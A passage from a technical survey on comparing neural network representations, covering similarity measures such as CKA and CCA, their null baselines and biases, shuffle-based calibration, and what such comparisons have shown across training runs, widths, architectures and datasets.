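Braun and colleagues then asked what might make networks with the same function adopt similar representations. Good performance on new data doesn't do so in their linear networks, and neither does resistance to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product W₁W₂. Resistance to noise in the weights does. Larger hidden activations amplify errors in W₂, and larger weights in W₂ amplify errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

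‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where H is the hidden layer's activation matrix. For network 1 this is 202 + 1.01 = 203.01. A network that copies its input through both layers has X as its hidden layer and a total of 4 + 2 = 6. The lowest possible total is 5.66, for a hidden layer equal to X multiplied by 0.84, or any rotation or reflection of that. All the most robust networks thus have the same distances between inputs, and CKA scores them as identical.

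Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. They also expanded networks without changing their function, for example by duplicating or rescaling neurons. Most of the expanded networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights.

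Training may avoid such strange solutions, particularly if it favours small weights. Two networks could then have similar representations because the training method favours certain solutions, as well as because the networks compute the same function. In Braun and colleagues' simulations with linear networks, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended more on the kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function.

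### Translating between representations without a task

A stitch trained on a task can exploit the receiver, so it is worth asking whether two representations can be matched without one. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) does this with anchors, a fixed set of inputs that both networks process. It describes every other input by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor:

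r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m))).

Here h(x) is the layer's activation for input x, a₁ to a_m are the anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling don't change these angles. Two layers that differ only in these ways therefore have identical relative representations, and later layers trained on one network's relative representations can use the other's without further training.

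If inputs 1 and 3 of the running example are the anchors, a fifth input with the row (1, 1) in X has the relative representation (0.707, 0.707). Its row in Y is (0, 1.414), but its relative representation is the same. In Z its row is (10, 1) and its relative representation is (0.995, 0.100), so stretching a single neuron does change the relative representation. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* notes that other similarity functions could ignore other changes, and that the effect of anchor choice needs more study.

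Anchors still require some inputs whose activations are available from both networks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that needs no such pairs. It works on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise whole texts. Each model has its own adapter, and all the models share a translator. Together, the adapters and translator map the embeddings into a common space, where two models' embeddings of the same text lie almost in the same place.

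Without pairs, we can match the points only by the shape of each cloud. The four points of X form a square, which fits onto the square formed by Y in eight ways, so we can't tell from shape alone which point in Y belongs to input 1. A large irregular cloud may fit in only one way, provided the other model's cloud has nearly the same shape.

The results below are for translating embeddings from one text encoder to two others, GTR and GTE. The matching rate is the share of texts whose translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any other candidate.

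| Target | Method | Average cosine with correct target | Matching rate | Average rank of correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0.00 | 2,774 |
| GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| GTE | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0.00 | 2,680 |

Optimal transport, a standard way to pair up two clouds of points, gave almost as high a cosine for GTE but matched essentially no texts correctly, so the matching rate is the more convincing figure. It also partly resolves the objection about clusters, since a map that only sent each cluster to the right place could not pick out individual texts within it. The encoders' embeddings must share a good deal of detailed geometry, and one proposed explanation is that capable networks converge on similar representations.

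## When a similarity score misleads

The matching rate for translated embeddings has an obvious baseline near zero, because a random guess among thousands of texts is almost never right, but most similarity scores have no obvious baseline. Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons would have a CKA of about 0.34 on 1,000 inputs, so a CKA of 0.34 doesn't by itself show that two such layers have something in common. The average score for unrelated layers, called the null baseline, depends on the measure, the number of inputs and often the width of the layers.

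### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Two layers with two neurons each, compared on four inputs, have a canonical correlation of 1 whatever they compute. Centring makes each neuron's four activations sum to zero, so they lie in a three-dimensional space. Each layer spans a plane through the origin of that space, and two such planes always share at least a line. The canonical correlation of 1 between X and R in the running example was therefore inevitable, and only their other correlation, which was 0, gives any information about the two layers.

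The same geometry gives the average for larger layers. In a space of n − 1 dimensions, a random direction has on average p/(n − 1) of its squared length inside any given subspace of p dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared canonical correlation as an average of exactly these shares, so for two unrelated layers its expected value is

p/(n − 1),

where p is the width of the wider layer and is at most n − 1. For two neurons and four inputs this is 2/3, the average of a certain 1 and an expected 1/3. For 512 neurons and 1,000 inputs it is 0.51, and 10,000 inputs would lower it to 0.05.

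CKA has a baseline too. Take two layers of d neurons whose activations are all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA multiplies the tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry:

- Each of the n diagonal entries is the dot product of an input with itself, a sum of d squares, so it is about d in both tables. Together the diagonals contribute n × d × d = nd².
- The roughly n² other entries are positive as often as negative. Their products cancel out on average and contribute nothing.
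- For the denominator, the squared entries of XXᵀ add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere, or nd(n + d) in all. The total for YYᵀ is the same, so the product of the two norms is also nd(n + d).

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that the baseline grows in proportion to d/n, which agrees with this formula when d is much smaller than n. The baseline for mKNN, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. The table gives the three baselines for 1,000 inputs and k = 10.

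| Neurons per layer | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Real layers usually have a lower CKA baseline than the table shows because a few directions hold most of their variance, so the effective number of dimensions replaces d. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the Procrustes score also rose with width, while the rank correlation of distances stayed near zero for unrelated layers.

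Width inflates CKA even when two layers share some signal. Suppose half of each neuron's variance comes from a signal it shares with one neuron in the other layer, and the rest is independent noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With n inputs and d neurons per layer, the approximation above becomes (0.25n + d)/(n + d). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.50 with 512 neurons and 0.92 with 8,000. A researcher who compared small models and then large ones on the same 1,000 inputs would see similarity rise steeply, even though the proportion of shared signal stayed the same.

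### Debiased CKA

The derivation also suggests a remedy. For unrelated layers, the whole numerator comes from the diagonals, where each table compares an input with itself, so we can leave the diagonals out. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on the diagonal, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. Debiased CKA replaces the product of the two tables with

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

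The last two terms in the square brackets do the centring. The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)). For unrelated layers, the score is close to zero on average and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue for using the debiased version to compare networks with brains, where the data tables often have far more columns than rows. They point out that papers kept using the biased version after 2019, and they recommend also running every comparison on random and shuffled data.

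Debiased CKA is still unreliable on a small sample. On the four inputs of the running example, the debiased CKA of X and Z is exactly 1, although their distances differ greatly and ordinary CKA gives 0.714. Debiasing also does not remove all the bias, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*.

Recording only some of the neurons, as almost every brain experiment does, also biases the score. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analyse this bias and correct for it in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. The score's denominator compares each layer with itself, and so pairs each recorded neuron with itself. This makes the denominator too large and the score too low. For example, suppose a brain region's activity spreads evenly over D dimensions, and we compare two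 separate random samples of N of its neurons. The score should be 1, since both samples come from the same region, but it is about N/(N + D), which is 0.5 for 100 neurons and 100 dimensions.

The two corrections can produce very different scores. In simulations with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the estimator from Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. They take this as a failure to correct for width. I think part of the gap arises because the two estimators are meant to measure different things. Noise that is independent in each neuron would average out over an unlimited population, so it should have little effect on an estimator meant for the whole population. For an artificial network, where all the neurons are available and the question concerns that network alone, debiased CKA is the more natural choice.

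### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This favours deep networks, because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score would average about 0.365 for two 10-layer networks (100 pairs) and about 0.379 for two 100-layer networks (10,000 pairs).

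The effect grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, and is weaker still because neighbouring layers resemble each other. But deeper networks also tend to be wider, so both errors shift the score in the same direction.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and search together by measuring the baseline instead of deriving it. Their procedure works for any similarity measure:

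1. Compute the score to be reported, s. If this is the highest score over all pairs of layers, compute all the pairs and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's activation matrices, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including any search.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with K at least 200.
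5. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the one in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201.
6. Report the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0), where s_max is the highest value the measure can take, usually 1.
7. Report the p-value as well, which is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1).

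In the example with half-shared variance, the raw score for 512 neurons was 0.504. If τ equals the baseline of 0.339, the calibrated score is 0.165/0.661 = 0.25, which is correct. With 8,000 neurons, the raw score is 0.917 and τ is 0.889, which again gives 0.25. In practice τ is slightly above the average shuffled score, so the calibrated score is slightly too low. Calibration also can't make up for having far too few inputs, because with 8,000 neurons it divides by only 0.111, which turns an error of 0.01 in the raw score into an error of 0.09.

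Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on random data with widths from 128 to 2,048 and between 128 and 4,096 inputs. Unrelated layers exceeded the threshold no more than 5 per cent of the time, as intended. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score, so step 3 has to include the search. The shuffles are quick for CKA and mKNN because each one only reorders a table the researcher has already computed.

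The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the two networks were unrelated, the true pairing of inputs would be statistically indistinguishable from a shuffled one. Grouped inputs violate this assumption. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 frames from 100 videos. Frames from the same video look alike to almost any network. A full shuffle breaks up these groups, so the shuffled scores are too low. The researcher should instead shuffle frames within each video or move whole videos together.

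A low p-value means only that the layers are related in some way, which is a weak claim when both networks process the same images. Xiong and colleagues object that an empirical zero point also does not remove the bias from recording only some neurons or inputs. The procedure is most useful for comparing scores across models of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues developed it to re-examine the claim that capable networks converge on one representation.

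### Outliers and harmless changes

Using many inputs doesn't help if a few of them dominate the score. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and the neurons' activations on four inputs are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). These are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If we add a fifth input on which both neurons have an activation of 10, CKA rises to 0.91, although the layers are still uncorrelated on the first four. Shuffling would reveal the problem, because one shuffle in five, on average, leaves the fifth input paired with itself and gives a score about as high.

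An outlier can also hide a similarity. Suppose a neuron has activations (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and the next layer's output depends only on whether each one is positive. Changing the last activation to 10 doesn't affect the output for any input, but the CKA between the old and new versions is 0.36. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived how CKA responds when the activations for some inputs shift together like this. They also showed that it is often possible to change a network's CKA substantially while hardly changing what the network does. Csiszárik and colleagues found the same when they trained a stitch to lower CKA without losing accuracy.

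mKNN is less exposed to outliers, because an input far from all the others is rarely among their nearest neighbours. With CKA, a simple check is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because they pass on a property that was obvious in the inputs. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are bright photographs and inputs 3 and 4 are dark ones. Each of two layers has one neuron for brightness and one for something else:

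| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (bright) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Input 2 (bright) | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Input 3 (dark) | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| Input 4 (dark) | (−5, −1) | (−5, 1) |

The CKA between the two layers is 0.998. If we remove brightness by subtracting each group's average, only the other neuron is left in each layer. These two neurons are uncorrelated, so CKA falls to 0.

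Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, use regression to correct for similarities between the raw inputs. They predict each layer's table of similarities from the input similarities, then compare the residuals. Without this correction, even untrained networks can have high scores.

A full shuffle doesn't solve this problem because it destroys the agreement about brightness along with everything else, so that agreement still counts as real similarity in the calibrated score. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which probably had little structure for the networks to pass on.

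Whether to remove inherited similarity depends on the question. Layers P and Q both represent brightness, and a later layer could detect it from either one. The similarity is misleading only if taken as evidence that training led both networks to the same solution.

### Testing the measures themselves

No one knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers must validate a similarity measure indirectly. Kornblith and colleagues checked whether a measure could match corresponding layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) instead requires a measure to respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour, such as how well a probe performs on a layer, and to ignore changes that don't.

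CKA would fail this requirement on the altered Z, which merged inputs 3 and 4 but still scored almost 1. Ding and colleagues made similar changes on a larger scale by deleting principal components, and also compared networks trained from different random starts. They found that different measures had different weaknesses, and that in some settings every measure failed. Procrustes distance, an older measure, did surprisingly well.

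Such tests assume that differences in representation match differences in behaviour. Braun and colleagues built networks that compute the same function but have very different distances between their representations of the inputs, so a measure that correctly detects this difference would fail the test. A good result is therefore evidence that a measure tracks behaviour in ordinary trained networks, not that it measures similarity in general.

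The broadest benchmark of similarity measures so far is *ReSi* by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), which covers 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Some of its tests check whether a measure's scores follow differences in accuracy or output. Others check whether the measure can separate networks deliberately trained differently, for instance with random labels. No measure did best in every case, so good results on image networks are little reason to trust a measure on language models.

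Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a different criterion in *Measuring the Measures*. They reasoned that a good measure should give higher scores to pairs of networks from the same family than to pairs from different families. They compared 35 image networks from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether training used labels, on 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. In the table, d′ is the gap between the average scores within and between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. AUROC treats pairs from the same family as the positive examples.

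| Measure | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.814 |

Of the three measures that fit a map between layers, those with less flexible maps separated the families better. This makes sense, because a flexible map can remove differences as well as find similarities. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion rests on intuition, since networks from different families may really have similar representations. A measure could also separate the families by a superficial difference, such as how the activations were pooled. The activations of convolutional networks usually came from a built-in pooling step, while Wu and colleagues averaged those of transformers over image patches.

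### Newer measures

Three proposals from 2026 each address a problem described above. The centred kernel distance (CKD), which Xiong and colleagues analyse, uses the same centred tables of dot products as CKA, each divided by its number of neurons. It measures the distance between the tables instead of the angle. Without CKA's division, an unbiased estimate of the squared distance is possible even when both the inputs and the neurons are samples. With M inputs and samples of N₁ and N₂ neurons, the variance of that estimate is at most a constant times

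CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

ε doesn't depend on the complexity of the inputs, so natural images need not require many more samples than simple patterns. The formula also shows how to divide a given number of measurements between inputs and neurons. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, ε is 0.03. Increasing the inputs alone to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.02, while using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons lowers it to 0.003. Experiments on trained networks and on recordings from monkeys' visual cortex fit this pattern. However, CKD depends on scale, so doubling all of a layer's activations changes the result. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

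Comparing whole networks at once would remove the need to search for the best pair of layers. Khandait and Gerken (2026) do this in *From Layers to Networks* by turning each layer's centred table of similarities into a random walk between inputs. The probability of a step from one input to another is 1/n plus a small multiple of their similarity. In X, a walk that starts at input 1 stays there with probability 0.5, moves to input 3 or 4 with probability 0.25 each, and never moves to input 2, which lies on the opposite side. For a single layer, comparing walks gives the same score as CKA. To combine layers, they let the walk take one step in each layer, which favours relations shared by several layers. They then compare the combined walks of the two networks.

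The paper reports the best results so far in several of ReSi's image and text settings, though not in all. The single-layer version of its method is identical to CKA, so it has the same null baseline. The whole-network version probably has one too, so it still needs a shuffle test.

In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a network to predict the similarity score of two layers from the weights that produce them, without using comparison inputs. They tested it on networks that were not in its training data. Once it has processed the weights, each comparison is about 37 times faster than computing the score directly. Its predictions also helped choose which layers to stitch from sets of 20 candidate connections, although it was not trained on stitching results.

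The method learns from scores such as CKA and mKNN, so it learns their errors too. Lin and colleagues found that the version that predicted scores most accurately did not always choose the best stitches. The method is therefore better suited to searching a large collection of models than to deciding whether two layers are alike.

### A procedure for comparing two layers

1. Decide what would count as the same representation, and choose a measure to match.
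2. Use many more inputs than neurons where possible, and the same inputs for every comparison. With CCA this is essential.
3. Choose the pair of layers in advance. If you search for the best pair, include the search in the calibration.
4. Use the debiased version of CKA, and add a measure of a different kind.
5. Shuffle the inputs at least 200 times to find the baseline, and keep related inputs together.
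6. Repeat the comparison without the most extreme inputs.
7. Compare the result with two reference scores, one between an untrained network and a trained one, and one between two copies trained from different random starts. A score near the first may come from the inputs alone, and a score near the second is about as high as one can expect.
8. If the conclusion concerns what the networks do, test it by intervention or stitching, since no similarity score can establish it.

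## What comparisons have shown across training runs, architectures and datasets

Most of the best-known findings about how networks resemble one another date from 2017 to 2021 and rest on SVCCA, PWCCA or ordinary CKA, usually without a shuffle test. Several also have support from a probe, an intervention or a different kind of measure, while others hold only in a narrower form than the original papers claimed.

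### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final representations before deeper layers did, except for the very top layers. Morcos and colleagues found the same order with PWCCA in LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Simple distances between activations also showed this order, but less clearly. In a deeper LSTM, the result changed noticeably when they replaced PWCCA's weighted average of the canonical correlations with a plain average.

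Part of this order may come from where the layers start. A first layer with random weights already passes on much of the input's structure, so an early layer may begin close to its final state. A fairer measure would be the fraction of its initial distance to the final state that each layer has covered. A layer whose similarity to its final state rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has covered half the distance, and so has one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

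Because of this order, Raghu and colleagues proposed Freeze Training, which reduces computation by ceasing to update the layers one after another from the bottom up. Each layer trains for a share of the total time equal to its number divided by the number of layers, so in a ten-layer network the first stops after 10 per cent of training and the fifth after half. If all layers take the same computation to update, this saves 45 per cent of the update computation. Averaged over ten runs on CIFAR-10, freezing seemed to improve accuracy on new images for both kinds of network.

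Freezing the early layers provides better evidence than the SVCCA scores, because it shows that these layers don't need the rest of their training. It doesn't show that they would have stopped changing, since the later layers may have adapted to the frozen layers' outputs.

In a comparison of an ImageNet network's layers with its output scores, a linear map could detect fire trucks at an earlier layer than it could tell dog breeds apart. Raghu's post on SVCCA described the fire truck as learned faster, but the comparison covered only the layers of a fully trained network, so it doesn't show when in training the network learned either. The null baseline is unlikely to explain the difference, because it is the same for every class when the layers and images are the same.

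### True labels, random labels and wider networks

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with one shared set of random labels. The second group could fit its labels only by memorising the images. Both groups fitted their training labels almost perfectly.

In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, whether they were trained on correct or random labels. In the later layers, those trained on correct labels resembled one another much more than those trained on random labels did. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels differed as much from each other as either did from a network trained on correct labels.

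The plain average of the canonical correlations shows the same broad pattern, but not the increase in similarity that PWCCA shows in the last two layers of the networks trained on correct labels. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found a consistent result with a very different measure: how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in another. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks on separate sets of images and replaced some of the labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the less similar the networks' second-to-last layers were by this measure.

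The agreement between early layers probably doesn't extend far into the network. In stitching experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the first half of a network trained entirely on random labels was not a good substitute for the receiving network's own first half.

Wider networks also learn more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter of the standard size to seven times it, which gives 128 to 3,584 filters in the last convolutional layer. The PWCCA distance between networks fell as width increased. They compared a random 128 filters from each network, because a wider layer would otherwise have a higher null baseline. They note that sampling so few filters should, if anything, make the wide networks look less alike.

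Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the trend with linear CKA on ten networks of each width. CKA approached 1 as width increased, and it did so at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones. Because the baseline of ordinary CKA also rises with width, these scores are weaker evidence of how much the similarity grew. The result applies only to whole layers. Brown and colleagues found that matches between single neurons hardly improved with width, so wide networks seem to share a representation space but not the axes defined by their individual neurons.

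### Whether similarity predicts accuracy

In the width experiment, networks that were more similar to one another also had higher test accuracy. The correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues measured the distance on training images and suggested that it might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

However, they varied only width, which affects both similarity and accuracy. A correlation across widths doesn't show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same width or networks that differ in other ways.

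Researchers trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and learning rates (the size of each training step), then compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, which matched the learning rates. All 200 had similar training errors, and many had similar test accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of these differences.

The clusters are probably real rather than an artefact of PWCCA, because they also appear in results that don't depend on canonical correlation. An earlier study had removed filters from the same networks one after another and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks in the same PWCCA cluster also grouped together when this robustness was plotted against the gap between training and test performance.

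Umar and Laio worked out a simple case exactly. Two networks, each with two linear layers, learn the same rule from separate noisy examples. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With α as the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, the correlation between the two hidden representations after training is

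ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

| α | ρ with SNR = 1 | ρ with SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Less noise always makes the two networks' representations more similar, but more data can make them less similar. At α = 1, called the interpolation threshold, each network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. Because the noise differs between the two training sets, the representations have nothing in common. With more data, the noise averages out. The proof assumes that both training sets vary along the same directions and that the learned weights have a simple form, but simulations without these assumptions closely matched the result.

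ReLU networks showed the same dip, and so did convolutional networks trained on anywhere from 100 images to half of CIFAR-10. In the ReLU networks, agreement fell near the threshold but did not disappear.

Umar and Laio conclude that agreement between networks is decoupled from their performance on new data. In the linear case with α above 1, networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same test error but agreed to different degrees. With very few examples, a higher signal-to-noise ratio increased both agreement and test error.

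Part of this comes from the choice of scale. Above the threshold, the standard formula for the extra error from noise is σ²/(α − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise. If we strengthen the signal and keep the noise fixed, agreement rises and this error stays the same, but the error falls as a fraction of the signal. When Umar and Laio varied the amount of data instead, agreement was lowest about where the error was highest, which fits the result of Morcos and colleagues.

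The −0.96 figure is therefore believable for one design trained at different widths. But similarity is not a safe general substitute for test data, because noise and learning rate can change it without a matching change in accuracy.

### Depth and architecture

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study the effect of extra layers in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes supported this finding, as their accuracy levelled off less than half-way through that network. In the shallower networks, probe accuracy kept improving deeper into the network.

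Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, did not have this problem. CKA showed a grid pattern, because the activations after each addition resembled one another while those inside the blocks did not. A comparison between layers can thus reflect a network's architecture as much as what it has learned. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron, were almost identical to the layers before them under SVCCA. This is expected, since SVCCA largely ignores scale.

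Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) that when a network was very wide or deep for the amount of training data, CKA showed a large block of consecutive layers with similar representations. These layers preserved and passed on a single dominant principal component. Outside the block, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations, but the block's representations differed in each trained network.

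The same three researchers explained the pattern in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). A small group of images that shared a simple feature, such as background colour, dominated the geometry of the layers in the block. The dominant images could change with the random seed. This is a larger-scale version of the problem of outliers inflating CKA.

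High CKA scores across a block of layers are therefore weak evidence that the layers treat most images alike. Researchers who find such a block should recompute the scores without the dominant images and fit a probe to each layer. The redundant layers that Kornblith and colleagues found partly pass this check, because probes stopped improving across them. A few extreme images could hardly explain that, though they might have inflated the CKA scores.

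Similar caution applies to comparisons between network designs. Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation to compare a convolutional network with a residual one and found that their lower layers were noticeably alike and their higher layers progressively less so. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that a vision transformer's layers resemble one another more uniformly than those of a convolutional network. It attributes this to attention, which lets even the early layers combine information from the whole image, and to strong residual connections, which carry features upwards. But a few large activations carried through those connections could also raise CKA throughout the network. The attention weights show directly that the two designs differ in how early they combine information, so that finding doesn't depend on CKA.

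### Training data and comparison inputs

The phrase "networks compared on different datasets" can mean two things. Let A(I) be the activation matrix of network A on a set of comparison inputs I. A similarity score for networks A and B has the form

s(A(I), B(I)).

Training A or B on different data can change the score because it changes the networks. Comparing them on a different set of inputs I can also change the score, even though the networks stay the same.

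The experiment with random labels is a clear case of the second kind. On the training images, the networks that had memorised random labels gave nearly identical final outputs, because they had all learned the same answers. On test images, their outputs disagreed, while those of networks trained on correct labels still agreed. A researcher who used only training images would conclude that the networks in each group had reached a common solution.

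### Changing what the networks learn from

Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, then compared them by CKA on the test images of each dataset. The early layers of the two groups of networks were similar, and the later layers less so. This was true on both test sets, so the later layers are unlikely to have differed only because one group was seeing unfamiliar images.

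Trained networks were also much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, so their early layers were not similar merely because they passed on the same input. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching results for networks trained on objects and scenes fit this pattern, apart from the first layer, where stitching is weak evidence.

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether shared early layers make networks trained on ordinary photographs useful for medical images, using photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Starting from ImageNet weights gave little benefit in accuracy over starting from random ones, and small, simple networks did about as well as the large standard designs. Any reuse of features was mainly in the lowest layers. Some of the gain in training speed did not come from features, since it remained with new random weights drawn with the same mean and variance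 as the ImageNet ones. Similarity between a layer before and after retraining is therefore not enough to show that the new task benefits from it, particularly in a large network whose weights need to change very little.

Augmentation is a finer way to change the training data. It alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or adding noise. People often expect it to make a network represent the altered versions of an image alike. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) point out that this doesn't tell us how the network represents unaltered images. They varied the augmentation and compared the networks on the same 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, using the Procrustes angle.

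As the training noise increased in small steps, the layer moved along an orderly path. A linear regression could predict the amount of noise used in training from the layer's response to clean images. Both results disappeared when the activations were compared directly, without the rotation step, even though all these networks had started from the same seed.

They then asked how large these changes are compared with the effect of a new seed. Let X₀ and Xₚ be a layer's activations after training without augmentation and with augmentation of strength p, and let i and j be two seeds. With d as the Procrustes angle, the two averages are

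D_aug = ½[d(X₀ⁱ, Xₚⁱ) + d(X₀ʲ, Xₚʲ)],

D_seed = ½[d(X₀ⁱ, X₀ʲ) + d(Xₚⁱ, Xₚʲ)].

Even weak augmentation, which added noise to a square patch of each training image, changed a network about as much as a new random seed did. Augmentation clearly had the larger effect only once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.2. This held for a residual network and a vision transformer. Attributing a difference between two networks to their training data therefore requires knowing how much networks differ when only the seed changes.

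He and colleagues also measured the angles between the paths of eight kinds of augmentation, all starting from the network without augmentation, and found angles of about 60 to 81 degrees. They suggest that the paths may have something in common, because random directions in a space with around a million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

But all the paths start from the same trained network, which has its own random peculiarities. Suppose each network contains an independent random part of squared length e², and each augmentation adds a shift of squared length a² at right angles to all the others. Ignoring the curvature of the space, the angle between two paths has the cosine

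e² / (a² + 2e²).

If a is zero, the angle is 60 degrees, because three equally distant networks form an equilateral triangle. If a² is 4.4 times e², the angle is 81 degrees. Augmentations with unrelated effects could therefore produce the whole range of angles.

A second finding doesn't depend on this baseline. He and colleagues averaged the predictions of networks trained with two kinds of augmentation, and accuracy tended to improve more when the angle between the two paths was larger. The angle could help in choosing networks to combine, though stronger augmentation might increase both the angle and the gain in accuracy.

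Task difficulty also matters, though the best recent evidence comes from weights rather than similarity scores. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to separate two classes of image. Some networks had an easy pair and others a hard one, such as the digits 7 and 9, but both kinds reached high accuracy. When the researchers replaced every weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign, the networks for the easy task still worked well, while those for the hard task fell to about chance.

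Removing the smallest weights before setting the rest to the same size restored much of the lost accuracy. Small weights have little effect in the original network, but they count as much as any other once all weights have the same size. The experiment shows that harder tasks can require more precise weights. These tests don't address whether harder tasks also produce different distances between inputs.

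### Changing the inputs used for the comparison

The largest study of comparison inputs is Ciernik and colleagues (2024), *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. It covers 64 trained vision models and 23 collections of images, from everyday photographs to medical scans. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a collection and compute the linear CKA between every two models on it. With 64 models, this gives a list of 2,016 scores.
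2. Do the same for every other collection.
3. Correlate the lists for each pair of collections. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively similar on one collection are also relatively similar on the other.

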